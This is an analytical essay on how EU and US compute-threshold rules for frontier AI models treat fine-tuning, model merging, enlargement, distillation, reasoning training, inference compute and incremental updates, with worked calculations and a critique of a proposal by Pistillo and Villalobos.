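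For a single modification, the gap is fairly small. Firm A's model must have been trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding a third to a smaller model's compute would not reach the threshold. The total can't exceed about 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines already tolerate an error of up to 30 percent in a provider's estimate, so a company could in good faith report 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that used 1.19 × 10^25. The gap becomes more worrying if further firms each add almost a third to the compute of the model they receive.

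Merging models creates another loophole, because the one-third test measures the compute used for the modification. Suppose firm A publishes a base model trained with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and firms B and C each publish a version trained with 2 × 10^24 more, or 29 percent of the original compute. Firm D downloads both versions and averages them. The training behind the merged model totals 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but D did almost none of it. The Commission would have to treat the compute behind one of the versions as part of D's modification, or rely on the broader test of significant change.

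A different rule applies if B doesn't know A's compute and can't estimate it. For an original model without systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. B's addition is nearly 90 times that, so B would become a provider with at least the lighter duties. In this example, B has fewer duties if it knows A's figure than if it doesn't. B may be able to estimate the figure, since parameters can be counted from published weights and developers sometimes disclose how many tokens they used.

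When a company fine-tunes a model through another company's servers, it can be unclear which of them is modifying the model. The Commission decides this case by case and treats control of the weights as an important factor. If the original provider keeps the weights while a customer supplies the data, the training may count toward the provider's total.

The AI Office's April draft would have covered firm B. If the original model was below 10^25, the draft added its compute to the modifier's. If the sum passed the threshold, the modifier was presumed to be a provider with systemic-risk duties. This applied only if the modifier knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. The AI Office explained that nobody would have assessed systemic risk for the original model, so the modifier had to do so for the finished one. This is a good reason, but the final guidelines contain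 no equivalent rule.

The draft was also stricter about large models. For a model already above 10^25 FLOP, it set the modifier's limit at a third of the threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, however much compute the original had used. Under the final guidelines, the limit for an open-weight model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is about 1.7 × 10^25, five times as high. A firm that added 10^25 FLOP to that model, as much as the entire threshold for a new model, would have had to assess its systemic risk again under the draft but would not normally be a provider under the final guidelines.

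The European Commission does not seem to have revised the guidelines in 2026. The publication page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates them to 18 July 2025 and shows no later version. In *EU AI Act News* (2026), Mayer Brown dates guidelines on these models to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but it describes the same 10^23 FLOP criterion for a general-purpose model and mentions no change to the counting rules, so the dates are probably mistakes.

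The same example can test the American rules if it is scaled up to their threshold. Training the original model uses 90 percent of the threshold amount, and later training brings the total to 119 percent.

| Rule | One developer does both runs | An unrelated firm does the later run |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Unclear | Unclear |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Apparently not covered | Apparently not covered |
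| California SB 53 | Covered | Apparently neither firm has duties |
| EU draft, April 2025 | Covered | Covered if the later firm knows, or should know, the original figure |
| EU guidelines, July 2025 | Covered | Apparently neither firm must notify |

### A 15 percent allowance

While Executive Order 14110 was still in force, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed ignoring fine-tuning that uses up to 15 percent of the original training compute. They reject counting all fine-tuning, partly because a developer just below the threshold might then try to stay there by skimping on training that aligns its model with human preferences.

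That concern is legitimate but narrow. Typical fine-tuning uses less than 1 percent of the compute used for pretraining, so it could push a model over 10^26 FLOP only if the model's training had already used more than about 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

They derive the 15 percent figure from a 2022 study of how language models improve with scale, known as the Chinchilla paper. The study measured test loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. Pistillo and Villalobos take the loss to be proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. They estimate from the paper's data that the loss varies by about 1 percent by chance (one standard deviation), so a fall of about 2 percent is needed for 95 percent confidence that a model has really improved. The new loss must then be 0.98 times the old one, and the required increase in compute is:

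new compute ÷ old compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The smallest increase that reliably shows up in the loss is therefore 14.4 percent, which they round up to 15 to avoid false positives. By the same formula, the EU's one-third limit corresponds to a fall in loss of about 4.2 percent, roughly twice the smallest detectable improvement.

The calculation is approximate. The Chinchilla relationship describes models whose size and data grow together, but fine-tuning usually adds data to a model of fixed size. The study's formula also includes a minimum loss that training cannot remove. Extra compute reduces only the loss above that minimum, so cutting total loss by 2 percent would take more than 14.4 percent extra compute.

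But average loss on general text can hide large gains in a particular skill. Pistillo and Villalobos show test results for three families of fine-tuned models: Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, which was fine-tuned on mathematics. Fine-tuning used less than 10 percent of the training compute in every case, but they conclude that it can significantly affect what models can do, particularly on narrow tasks. They also cite UL2R, a training method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the pretraining compute. A regulator worried about one dangerous skill, such as hacking, can't assume that fine-tuning starts to matter only at 15 percent.

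The proposal also lets some models exceed the threshold. If a developer trains a model with 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP and then adds 14 percent, or 1.26 × 10^25, the real total is 1.026 × 10^26, but the fine-tuning does not count because it is below the allowance. The same can happen to any model that starts above about 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP. This gap is smaller than the EU's because the excess is at most 15 percent and repeated additions count together. But it also applies when one developer does all the work, a case that SB 53 and the EU guidelines already cover by adding the runs together.

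Pistillo and Villalobos give an example that doesn't follow from their rule. They write that, with a 15 percent limit, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall within the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. But adding 15 percent to the compute of such a model gives only about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a fifth of the threshold. To reach it, the developer would have to add 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the original compute.

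They may have confused the size of the original model with the size of the fine-tuning run, since 1.5 × 10^25 is 15 percent of 10^26. That would also fit their estimate that fine-tuning above the limit would cost more than $15 million, which is 15 percent of the $100 million they give for a run of 10^26.

The slip affects their case that the rule would be easy to enforce. They note that fewer than 10 developers appeared to have trained models above 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and infer that regulators could monitor them all. But 1.5 × 10^25 isn't the cutoff for which developers the rule would affect. A developer with a model at 10^25 could reach the threshold by adding nine times as much compute, while one at 1.5 × 10^25 that added 20 percent would remain far below it. Few developers could afford such runs, though, so their conclusion may still be right.

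An allowance for small changes makes more sense when the original model is already above the threshold. Its developer already has duties, and without an allowance the law might extend them to everyone who adapts the model. Nobody has assessed a model below the threshold, and leaving some of its training out of the count makes it less likely that anyone will. The EU's April draft made roughly this distinction, with a minimum size for changes to models above 10^25 FLOP and a simple sum of training compute for models below it. Of the rules compared here, the draft's deals best with chains of firms, provided each firm can find out how much compute went into the weights it starts from.

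### How much compute enlargement saves

Enlarging a model could help a developer avoid review in two ways. First, the original training and the later training could each stay below the threshold while their sum exceeds it. The EU guidelines address this by counting the compute used to train any weights that a new model starts from. Second, enlarging a model is more efficient than training one from scratch, so even the sum could stay below the threshold, and the finished model might still be as capable as one trained from scratch with compute above it.

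Pistillo and Villalobos put the savings at between 20 and 76 percent, depending on the method. Their evidence comes from experiments published between 2022 and 2024:

| Model | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| GPT2-Medium (language) | 22.5 percent |
| BERT-Base (language) | 39.2 or 44.7 percent, depending on the method |
| GPT-Base (language) | 59.9 percent |
| DeiT-B (images) | 76.4 percent |

These models are far smaller than current frontier models, and the highest figure comes from an image model. The table suggests a range of roughly 20 to 60 percent for language models alone. The experiments show that the method works, but they are weak evidence of how much a developer would save on a run near 10^26 FLOP.

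Pistillo and Villalobos recommend a lower threshold for enlarged models of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or, more cautiously, 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24. They reason that if enlarging a model saves a share s of the compute, a developer needs only (1 − s) × 10^26 FLOP to match a model trained from scratch with 10^26. The developer would need 8 × 10^25 FLOP with a saving of 20 percent and 2.4 × 10^25 with a saving of 76 percent.

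Their main figure of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore right only if enlarging a model saves half the compute. If it saves 20 percent, an enlarged model at that limit is equivalent to one trained from scratch with 6.25 × 10^25 FLOP, and the rule would cover models well below the intended level. If it saves 76 percent, the equivalent is about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the rule would miss models far more capable than intended.

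A special threshold would also treat enlargement differently from other ways of using compute more efficiently. A developer that gets the same saving from cleaner data or a better network design would still have the full 10^26 threshold. It would be odd to penalise only the method that reuses old weights, since the total already includes the compute that trained them. If training in general becomes more efficient, a legislature can lower the threshold for every model.

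## Distillation and training on another model's outputs

A law can count the compute used to train the weights a model inherits, but a distilled student model receives only outputs from its teacher. Much of the student's ability may therefore come from the teacher's training compute, which isn't included in the student's total. This makes distillation harder to regulate than further training.

### Three computing costs

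Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, run it to produce outputs, and train the student on those outputs. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the American threshold, and never releases it. The teacher has 400 billion active parameters, meaning those used to process any one token. (Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time.) The teacher generates 5 trillion tokens of text. The company mixes these with 10 trillion tokens from other sources and trains a student with 30 billion parameters on all 15 trillion.

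Writing a token takes only a forward pass, about a third of the operations per active parameter that training on it would take. The costs are then:

| Cost | Calculation | FLOP | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | Given | 2 × 10^26 | 96.8 percent |
| Running the teacher | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) | 4 × 10^24 | 1.9 percent |
| Training the student | 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 2.7 × 10^24 | 1.3 percent |

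The model is far below every systemic-risk or frontier threshold if a law counts only the last row. Adding up all three rows puts it at twice the American threshold, but that overstates what the student received. A model with 30 billion parameters can't absorb all of its teacher's knowledge, and a company that made ten students would count the same teacher ten times.

### Learning from probabilities or from text

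To train a student on the teacher's probabilities, the developer runs the same passage through both models. At each point the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 7 percent and most other words almost nothing. The student learns that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than a random word, which it would not learn from the correct answer alone. The developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, which a company always has for its own models but may not have for a rival's.

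A student model trained on text learns from the teacher's answers as it would from human writing. It gets less information from each token than it would from the teacher's full output probabilities, but anyone with an account on the teacher's service can collect the answers. People can also store, sell or publish them and mix them with human writing, which makes them harder for a regulator to trace.

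The two methods can also require different amounts of compute. If the company in the example wanted the teacher's probabilities for all 15 trillion tokens, the teacher would have to process each one. That would take 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as generating 5 trillion tokens.

### How much ability the student gains

How much of the teacher's compute a law should count depends on how much the student gains from it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can match the teacher with up to about ten times less compute. They include two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained model guides a new one, which may go on to surpass it. In reincarnation, a developer reuses earlier models to train a new one faster. Their evidence comes from experiments published before 2025:

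| Model or technique | Reported saving |
|---|---|
| Best distilled models in one set of language experiments | 60 percent less compute than undistilled models with the same performance |
| Orca, which learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 10 times less compute than ChatGPT |
| TinyBERT | 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, BERT |
| DistilBERT | 40 percent smaller than BERT |
| MiniMA, distilled from LLaMA2-7B | 50 times less compute |
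| Kickstarting | 9.58 times fewer steps to match a model trained from scratch |
| Reincarnation | 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier model, 2 to 5 times less to surpass it |

These figures measure different things. TinyBERT's smaller size relative to BERT doesn't show how much compute an ordinary model would need to match TinyBERT's performance. The 60 percent figure does measure that kind of saving for language models, but it is equivalent to a 2.5-fold saving, well short of tenfold. Kickstarting also has a suitable comparison, but its result comes from reinforcement learning, so it may not apply to a large language model.

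With a 2.5-fold compute saving, the student in the example would match an ordinary model trained with about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. With a tenfold saving, that figure would rise to 2.7 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold but only about a quarter of the American one. It would pass 10^26 only if the saving were close to the 50-fold figure for MiniMA. Most of this evidence therefore suggests that using an unreleased teacher above 10^26 FLOP does not by itself make a small student as capable as a model that American law would cover.

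Averages may understate the danger, however. A developer could have the teacher generate much of the 5 trillion tokens on programming or biology. The student might then nearly match the teacher in one risky field while remaining much weaker overall.

### What the EU counts

The EU counts the cost of running the teacher but not the cost of training it. The AI Act's preamble lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities whose compute counts toward the 10^25 threshold, and the European Commission explains in its guidelines how to apply this:

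- The provider may leave out the compute used to train the teacher.
- It should count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including data it later discards.
- It may leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible.

The Commission gives the example of a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. All 100 count, because the provider could not have selected the best ten without making the rest.

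If the company in the example keeps everything the teacher generates, its total is 4 × 10^24 plus 2.7 × 10^24, or 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about two-thirds of the threshold. If it discards half, the teacher must generate 10 trillion tokens to yield 5 trillion, and the total rises to 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. The company crosses the threshold once it discards more than about 45 percent. Discarding that much is quite possible, since a developer may have the teacher generate many solutions to a mathematics problem and keep only the correct ones.

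The guidelines also let providers leave out failed experiments in generating synthetic data, if they discard the results. This gives a company close to the threshold a reason to call a rejected batch a failed experiment. A batch seems to count if any of it was used to train the student model, but a company could choose its batches with that in mind.

The rule on synthetic data does not mention probabilities. But under the Commission's general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and the exception for teachers covers only the compute used to train them. The company would therefore probably have to count the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP needed to get probabilities for all 15 trillion tokens. That would bring its total to 1.47 × 10^25 FLOP, so this method of distillation would put the same teacher and student over the threshold.

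The EU's count therefore depends on how heavily a developer used the teacher and how much compute the teacher takes to run, but not directly on how capable the teacher is. If the teacher had only 100 billion active parameters and wrote equally good text, generating the data would take 10^24 FLOP and the total would fall to 3.7 × 10^24, but the student would be no less dangerous.

The Commission gives no reason for leaving out the teacher's training. It may have wanted to avoid applying the heaviest duties to every small model with a large teacher. But if the company had built the student from the teacher's weights, it would have had to count the full 2 × 10^26.

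A defender of the exclusion could answer that a company has separate duties for a teacher above 10^25 FLOP. This works if the company releases the teacher. If the teacher stays internal, the company might argue that it falls outside the AI Act, whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development "before they are placed on the market". A regulator could reply that this exception is for models being prepared for release, not for one that a company uses indefinitely to produce commercial models.

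The Commission exempts public model-generated data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public material. That makes sense for a developer that gathers text from the web without knowing which pages a model wrote, but less so for a company that generated the data itself and then published it. The company that discarded half its data and reached 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP could put the data online and argue that its total was only 2.7 × 10^24. Few companies would give competitors trillions of tokens of good training data to avoid notifying the Commission, but a company that was going to publish its data anyway would lose nothing. The guidelines could prevent this by counting any data that the provider generated or commissioned, even if it later published them.

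### New York's distillation clause

New York tried to cover student models directly in the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025. The signed text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, using compute that cost more than $100 million. It also included any model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million.

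The act defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This covers training on the larger model's probabilities or on its text. An earlier version of the bill, also published by the New York State Senate, set no minimum cost in the distillation clause and counted all the compute used in training. The version that passed added a $5 million minimum and counted only the final training run.

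These changes would have left out the student in the example. If 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, as Pistillo and Villalobos estimate, then 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP costs about $2.7 million. Running the teacher would cost roughly another $4 million at the same rate, but it isn't part of the student's final training run. A student with 30 billion parameters would have had to train on about 28 trillion tokens to reach $5 million. Like SB 1047's dollar limits, the minimum would have exempted larger models as computing became cheaper. A teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would no longer have met the definition once prices had fallen by half.

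The wording left other gaps. The clause covered a student only if its teacher qualified as a frontier model through its own training rather than through distillation, so it didn't cover a model taught by that student. It also didn't cover a student as large as its teacher. Because it covered only supervised learning, a large model could have graded a smaller one's attempts during reinforcement learning without bringing the smaller one under the law. The act also set no test for "similar or equivalent capabilities", which left developers and the state to argue over how close a student's capabilities had to be to its teacher's.

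In *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, Lapowsky writes that the clause was meant to reach companies like DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had reportedly trained models by distillation. I doubt it would have done so reliably. Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2024, so a model distilled before then probably had no teacher large enough to trigger the clause. The act's duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. A company that trained only distilled models, at $6 million each, would have needed 17 of them to pass that figure.

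Before signing the act, Hochul proposed replacing its entire text with language from California's SB 53, which has no distillation clause. "They just let China off the hook," one unnamed source told Lapowsky. Hochul's spokesperson declined to discuss the details.

Governor Hochul gave only general reasons for the amendments. Her signing memo, which appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lists agreed changes such as published safety frameworks and a new state office, but not the removal of the distillation clause. The firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul thought the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and that the amendments addressed this by following California. The distillation clause was vague about capabilities, but the legislature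 could have fixed that by naming a test. It seems to have dropped the clause when it copied California's definitions, and neither the memo nor the law firm gives a reason for excluding distilled models.

Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They removed the distillation clause and took the definition of a frontier model almost word for word from California, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

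The clause may have been in force for eight days, too short a time to have had much practical effect. The original act was to take effect 90 days after signing, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force* gives that date as 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, moved the start to 1 January 2027.

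The amended law will still cover the company in the example, whether or not it releases the teacher, because it used more than 10^26 FLOP to train it. If the company is large enough, it must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using the teacher internally. But the law requires transparency and incident reports only for frontier models. The student isn't one, so the company could release it without a transparency report and would not have to report a serious incident involving it.

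New York could close part of this gap without a new statute. The amended act lets the state's new AI office consider additional reporting requirements, so the office might require companies to list the models they distill from frontier models. Cooley notes that California's law gives its agency no similar power.

### Covering the student through its teacher

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two rules. One would cover a student model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, regardless of the student's size or whether the developer releases the teacher. The other would lower the threshold for models made by distillation, kickstarting or reincarnation, in proportion to the compute these techniques save. If they cut compute tenfold, the American threshold would fall to 10^25 FLOP and the EU's to 10^24.

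The rules address different ways of avoiding review. A rule that covers student models when their teacher is covered applies to a company that keeps a large teacher secret and sells only its students, as in case C above. It doesn't apply if the teacher is below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos worry that a developer could use such a teacher to make a student as capable as a model above the threshold. The lower threshold is meant to cover that student.

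This seems a smaller problem for ordinary distillation, since a student that imitates its teacher generally ends up no more capable than the teacher, and the law did not require a review of the teacher. The concern is stronger for kickstarting and reincarnation, because students trained in these ways can surpass their teachers.

The lower threshold also depends heavily on the estimated saving. If distillation saves 60 percent of the compute, the adjusted thresholds should be 4 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The student model in the example, at 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, is above the EU threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos propose but below the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that a 60 percent saving supports. In its comments on a draft of the California report, LawAI, a legal research institute, lists distillation alongside more efficient algorithms and hardware as developments that may make compute thresholds obsolete,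 and it supports updating thresholds over time. If most developers distill, lowering the general threshold would be simpler than keeping a separate one for distilled models.

Congress has not adopted either approach. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts a model's original training and later modifications toward a threshold of 10^26 operations, much as California does, and its definition has no distillation clause. The bill would let the responsible official raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so the official could not set a lower one for student models.

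California's vetoed SB 1047 came closer to covering distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos think its category of "covered model derivatives" could have included reused models, since it covered modified copies of large models. But a student model with its own weights is not a copy in the usual sense, so the state would have had a hard time arguing that the category included it.

The rules give these results for the example:

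| Rule | Amount compared | Threshold | Student covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 | Probably not |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and July 2026 FRONTIER Act | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 | No |
| RAISE Act as signed in 2025 | About $2.7 million | $5 million | No |
| EU guidelines, company keeps all the text | 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 | No |
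| EU guidelines, company discards half the text | 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | Yes |
| EU guidelines, probabilities for every token | 1.47 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | Probably |
| Lower threshold, United States | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 | No |
| Lower threshold, EU | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 | Yes |
| Coverage through the teacher | 2 × 10^26 FLOP (teacher) | 10^26 or 10^25 | Yes |

In the EU rows, "covered" means subject to the duties for models with systemic risk. The student model is subject to the lighter duties for general-purpose models either way, because its own training exceeds 10^23 FLOP.

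Coverage through the teacher is the only rule in the table that covers the student in both jurisdictions, and it is also the broadest. As Pistillo and Villalobos state it, the rule sets no minimum size for the student and no minimum amount of training on the teacher's outputs. A hobbyist who trained a tiny model on a few thousand answers from a large one would have made a covered model. The lower threshold has a similar problem, because a developer that mixed a little of another model's text into its data might have its threshold cut by a factor of ten. Either rule needs a minimum share of training data from the teacher, and coverage through the teacher also needs a minimum size for the student.

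### Objections to counting the teacher

The law firm Burgher Gray objected to the New York clause on behalf of small companies. In *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), it describes a startup with $30 million in capital that has spent $5 million on distillation and must now write safety protocols for disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 people. This is wrong under the signed act, because the startup would not have spent the $100 million that made a developer subject to those duties.

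The objection is stronger against the rules that Pistillo and Villalobos propose. They argue that enforcement would be manageable because, at the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had trained models above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 above 10^24. But they acknowledge that distillation is cheap enough for these numbers to grow quickly, and that a team of six made Orca. A minimum size would protect most small developers, and it should be set in FLOP, not dollars. The law could also let a small company rely on the teacher developer's existing safety tests where they are relevant to the student.

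Synthetic data is also hard to track, because text from AI models is now all over the web and no developer can identify all of it. If a law counted any amount, almost every new model would have several teachers, most unknown to its developer. But a company that sets out to generate 5 trillion tokens has to reserve chips for the work or pay another company to do it, so it will have records. A law can therefore count data that a developer generated or ordered for training and ignore what the developer picked up by accident.

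Some cases would still be unclear, such as when a company trains a student on answers that the teacher generated for paying customers. The teacher would have generated those answers anyway, so distillation doesn't increase the compute used to run it. Read literally, the EU guidelines still count that compute because it generated the data. This is probably the better result, since the student learns as much from an answer generated for a customer as from one generated for training.

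Compute is hardest to track when the teacher model belongs to another company. A developer that buys answers from a rival's model may not know how many active parameters the model has, and without that figure it can't calculate the compute used to run it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider can give a best estimate and should document its assumptions, but an outsider's estimate could be off by far more than the 30 percent allowed.

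A rule that covers a model based on its teacher requires less information, because the developer only has to know whether the teacher is above the threshold. Under the California and New York laws, the developer could often find this out from the teacher's transparency report. This wouldn't work for an unreleased teacher, but the developer would rarely have access to one.

Some companies also distill rivals' models without permission. By 2026 the US government was treating this as a security problem. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a policy memo from the think tank IAPS, describes a bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and a White House memorandum of 23 April on "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models". IAPS wants the government to go further, for example by addressing the link between these attacks and access to advanced chips.

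These measures aim to stop foreign rivals from taking American companies' work, not to decide which models need review. The two problems overlap, because a company that hides its distillation from the teacher's owner is unlikely to report it to a regulator. A regulator would also need information from both companies. The teacher's owner may notice thousands of accounts sending suspicious questions but can't see what the other company trains, while the student's developer knows what it trained on but has reason to keep quiet.

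A student may need its own review even if someone has already reviewed its teacher. The student generally can't do more than the teacher, but a review also covers safeguards, and these may not carry over. A teacher may refuse to help with weapons because its developer trained it to, while the student learns only from the answers its own developer selects. A small student is also cheaper to run and easier to publish with its weights, after which nobody can withdraw it. And if the teacher was never released, there may be no public report on it.

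These objections are weakest when the same company owns both models. The company knows how much compute the teacher used and how much text the teacher generated, and the state laws already cover the company because of the teacher. Requiring it to include large students in its transparency and incident reports would add little work and would not affect startups that distill other companies' models. A legislature could start with companies that own both models and postpone rules for distilling another company's model until it has a reliable way to trace the teacher's outputs.

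## Capability gained in small steps

A regulator can count the compute used to train a distilled student model, but developers can also improve a model with training that adds little to its total compute, or with no training at all. Adding up compute does little to catch these gains, because the total is accurate but still below the threshold. Developers can also release improvements gradually, and whether those updates ever trigger a review depends on which earlier model each one is compared with.

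### Training a model to reason

Developers teach a model to reason by having it write long solutions to problems with checkable answers and applying reinforcement learning to the results. The best-known measurement of the gain comes from 2025, when the research group Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that have since been replaced, GPT-4o and o1-high. The second had undergone reasoning training and also used more computation for each answer. It scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while GPT-4o scored 48 percent. On the hardest problems in a mathematics test called MATH, o1-high scored 95 percent and GPT-4o scored 50 percent. Epoch AI's best guess was that the extra training took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, but OpenAI had not published the figure, and it wasn't certain that o1 was built from GPT-4o.

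The same compute would have achieved very little if used for further pretraining. By the formula behind Pistillo and Villalobos's 15 percent allowance, 10 percent more compute lowers a model's loss by only about 1.4 percent. Yet if a developer adds 10 percent more compute to a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the total is 8.8 × 10^25 whether the addition is pretraining or reinforcement learning, and the model stays below the American threshold. California and the EU both count reinforcement learning, but at the same rate as any other training.

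DeepSeek disclosed more than OpenAI did. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1-Zero model improved from 10 to 71 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition through training that used about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pretraining.

Newer evidence comes from trends across many models. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist examined an Epoch AI index that combines many test results. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The comment suggests that Anthropic's jump was the same effect arriving later, while others attribute it to AI helping with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is more cautious about the cause of the 2024 jump, because heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning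 and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months.

Thresholds may catch this kind of training more often as developers do more of it. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. If reasoning training starts at 10 percent of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase makes the two equal and brings the total for the model in the example to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. But Epoch AI warns that if the method stays this productive at larger scales, a model trained with a fraction of the threshold amount could have abilities well beyond those the threshold was meant to catch.

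### More computation for each answer

A model can also do better on a question by using more computation when it answers. It can reason for longer, or write many answers and have a checking procedure pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments with the second method. On a mathematics test, generating ten times as many answers helped as much as using five times the training compute. On a programming test, generating a thousand times as many answers helped more than using a hundred times the training compute. None of this computation counts toward a training threshold, except in the EU if the answers later become training data.

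Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting it into an equivalent amount of training compute:

| Increase in computation per answer | Equivalent increase in training compute |
|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| 100,000 to 1 million times (mathematics and programming only) | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

For most tasks the benefit levels off after the first row. A regulator would multiply the model's actual training compute by the figure on the right and compare the result with the threshold.

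The paper's worked example contains an error. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP to answer, and the developer raises this to 10^15. The paper calls this an increase of three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute. The model would then count as a 10^26 model and exceed the EU's threshold. But going from 10^11 to 10^15 is four orders of magnitude. The intended figure was probably 10^14, which appears in an earlier example. Counting four orders instead of three makes no difference for most tasks, because the benefit of using more compute to answer has already levelled off. For mathematics and programming, the equivalent would be somewhat more than 10^26.

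The normal amount is a bigger problem. Pistillo and Villalobos set it at 10^11 FLOP per request, but a model uses roughly that much for a single token. At the usual ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has about 91 billion parameters and uses 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP, more than a thousand times the normal amount. The rule needs a realistic figure for an ordinary answer, because read literally it would multiply the training compute of almost every chatbot by a hundred.

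Pistillo and Villalobos thought the cost of long answers might deter developers, but that has not happened. By mid-2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others had released reasoning models, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. Pistillo and Villalobos also had a doubt about enforcement, which still holds. If more computation per answer can match a 10,000-fold increase in training compute in programming, a model trained with only 10^22 FLOP could count as a 10^26 model. Hundreds of models were already above 10^23 at the end of 2024, and even more were above 10^22.

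Even with better numbers, the conversion would still be an awkward trigger for review because, unlike training compute, the computation spent on an answer is chosen each time the model is used. A customer can pay for more, and anyone who downloads the weights can use as much as they can afford. The conversion makes more sense as an instruction to reviewers, who could test a model at the highest setting its developer offers, or higher if the weights are public.

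### Tools and surrounding software

Developers can improve a model without further training by connecting it to other software. A model that can run programs can test its own code, and one that can search the web doesn't have to rely on memory. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them. It also cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, as software that makes the same model far more useful.

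A compute threshold can't measure any of this, and a definition of "model" may not cover it either. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that the EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose "models", which was a reasonable word when legislators chose it, but that "systems" and "agents" built around models may now be a significant source of risk. Outsiders also build these systems and agents, often after the model's release, so a reviewer who wants to know what a model could do has to guess which tools people will build for it.

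### Which earlier model to compare with

Once a model has had a review, its developer shouldn't need another for every minor update. The rule therefore has to set how much change is enough and which earlier model, the baseline, to measure the change from. If the baseline is the previous version, a new version needs review when

size of new version ÷ size of previous version > 1 + limit

Size here can mean training compute or any other measure a regulator chooses. A developer can satisfy this rule indefinitely by taking small steps. Five steps of 14 percent, each below a 15 percent limit, multiply the size by 1.14^5, or about 1.93. Eighteen such steps multiply it by more than ten without requiring a second review. Under a limit of one-third, three steps of 33 percent multiply the size by 1.33^3, or about 2.35.

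The gap closes if the baseline is the last version that had a full review:

size of new version ÷ size of last reviewed version > 1 + limit

| Updates | Total growth | Reviews if measured from the previous version | Reviews if measured from the last reviewed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 14 percent, limit 15 percent | 1.93 times | None | Two, at the second and fourth updates |
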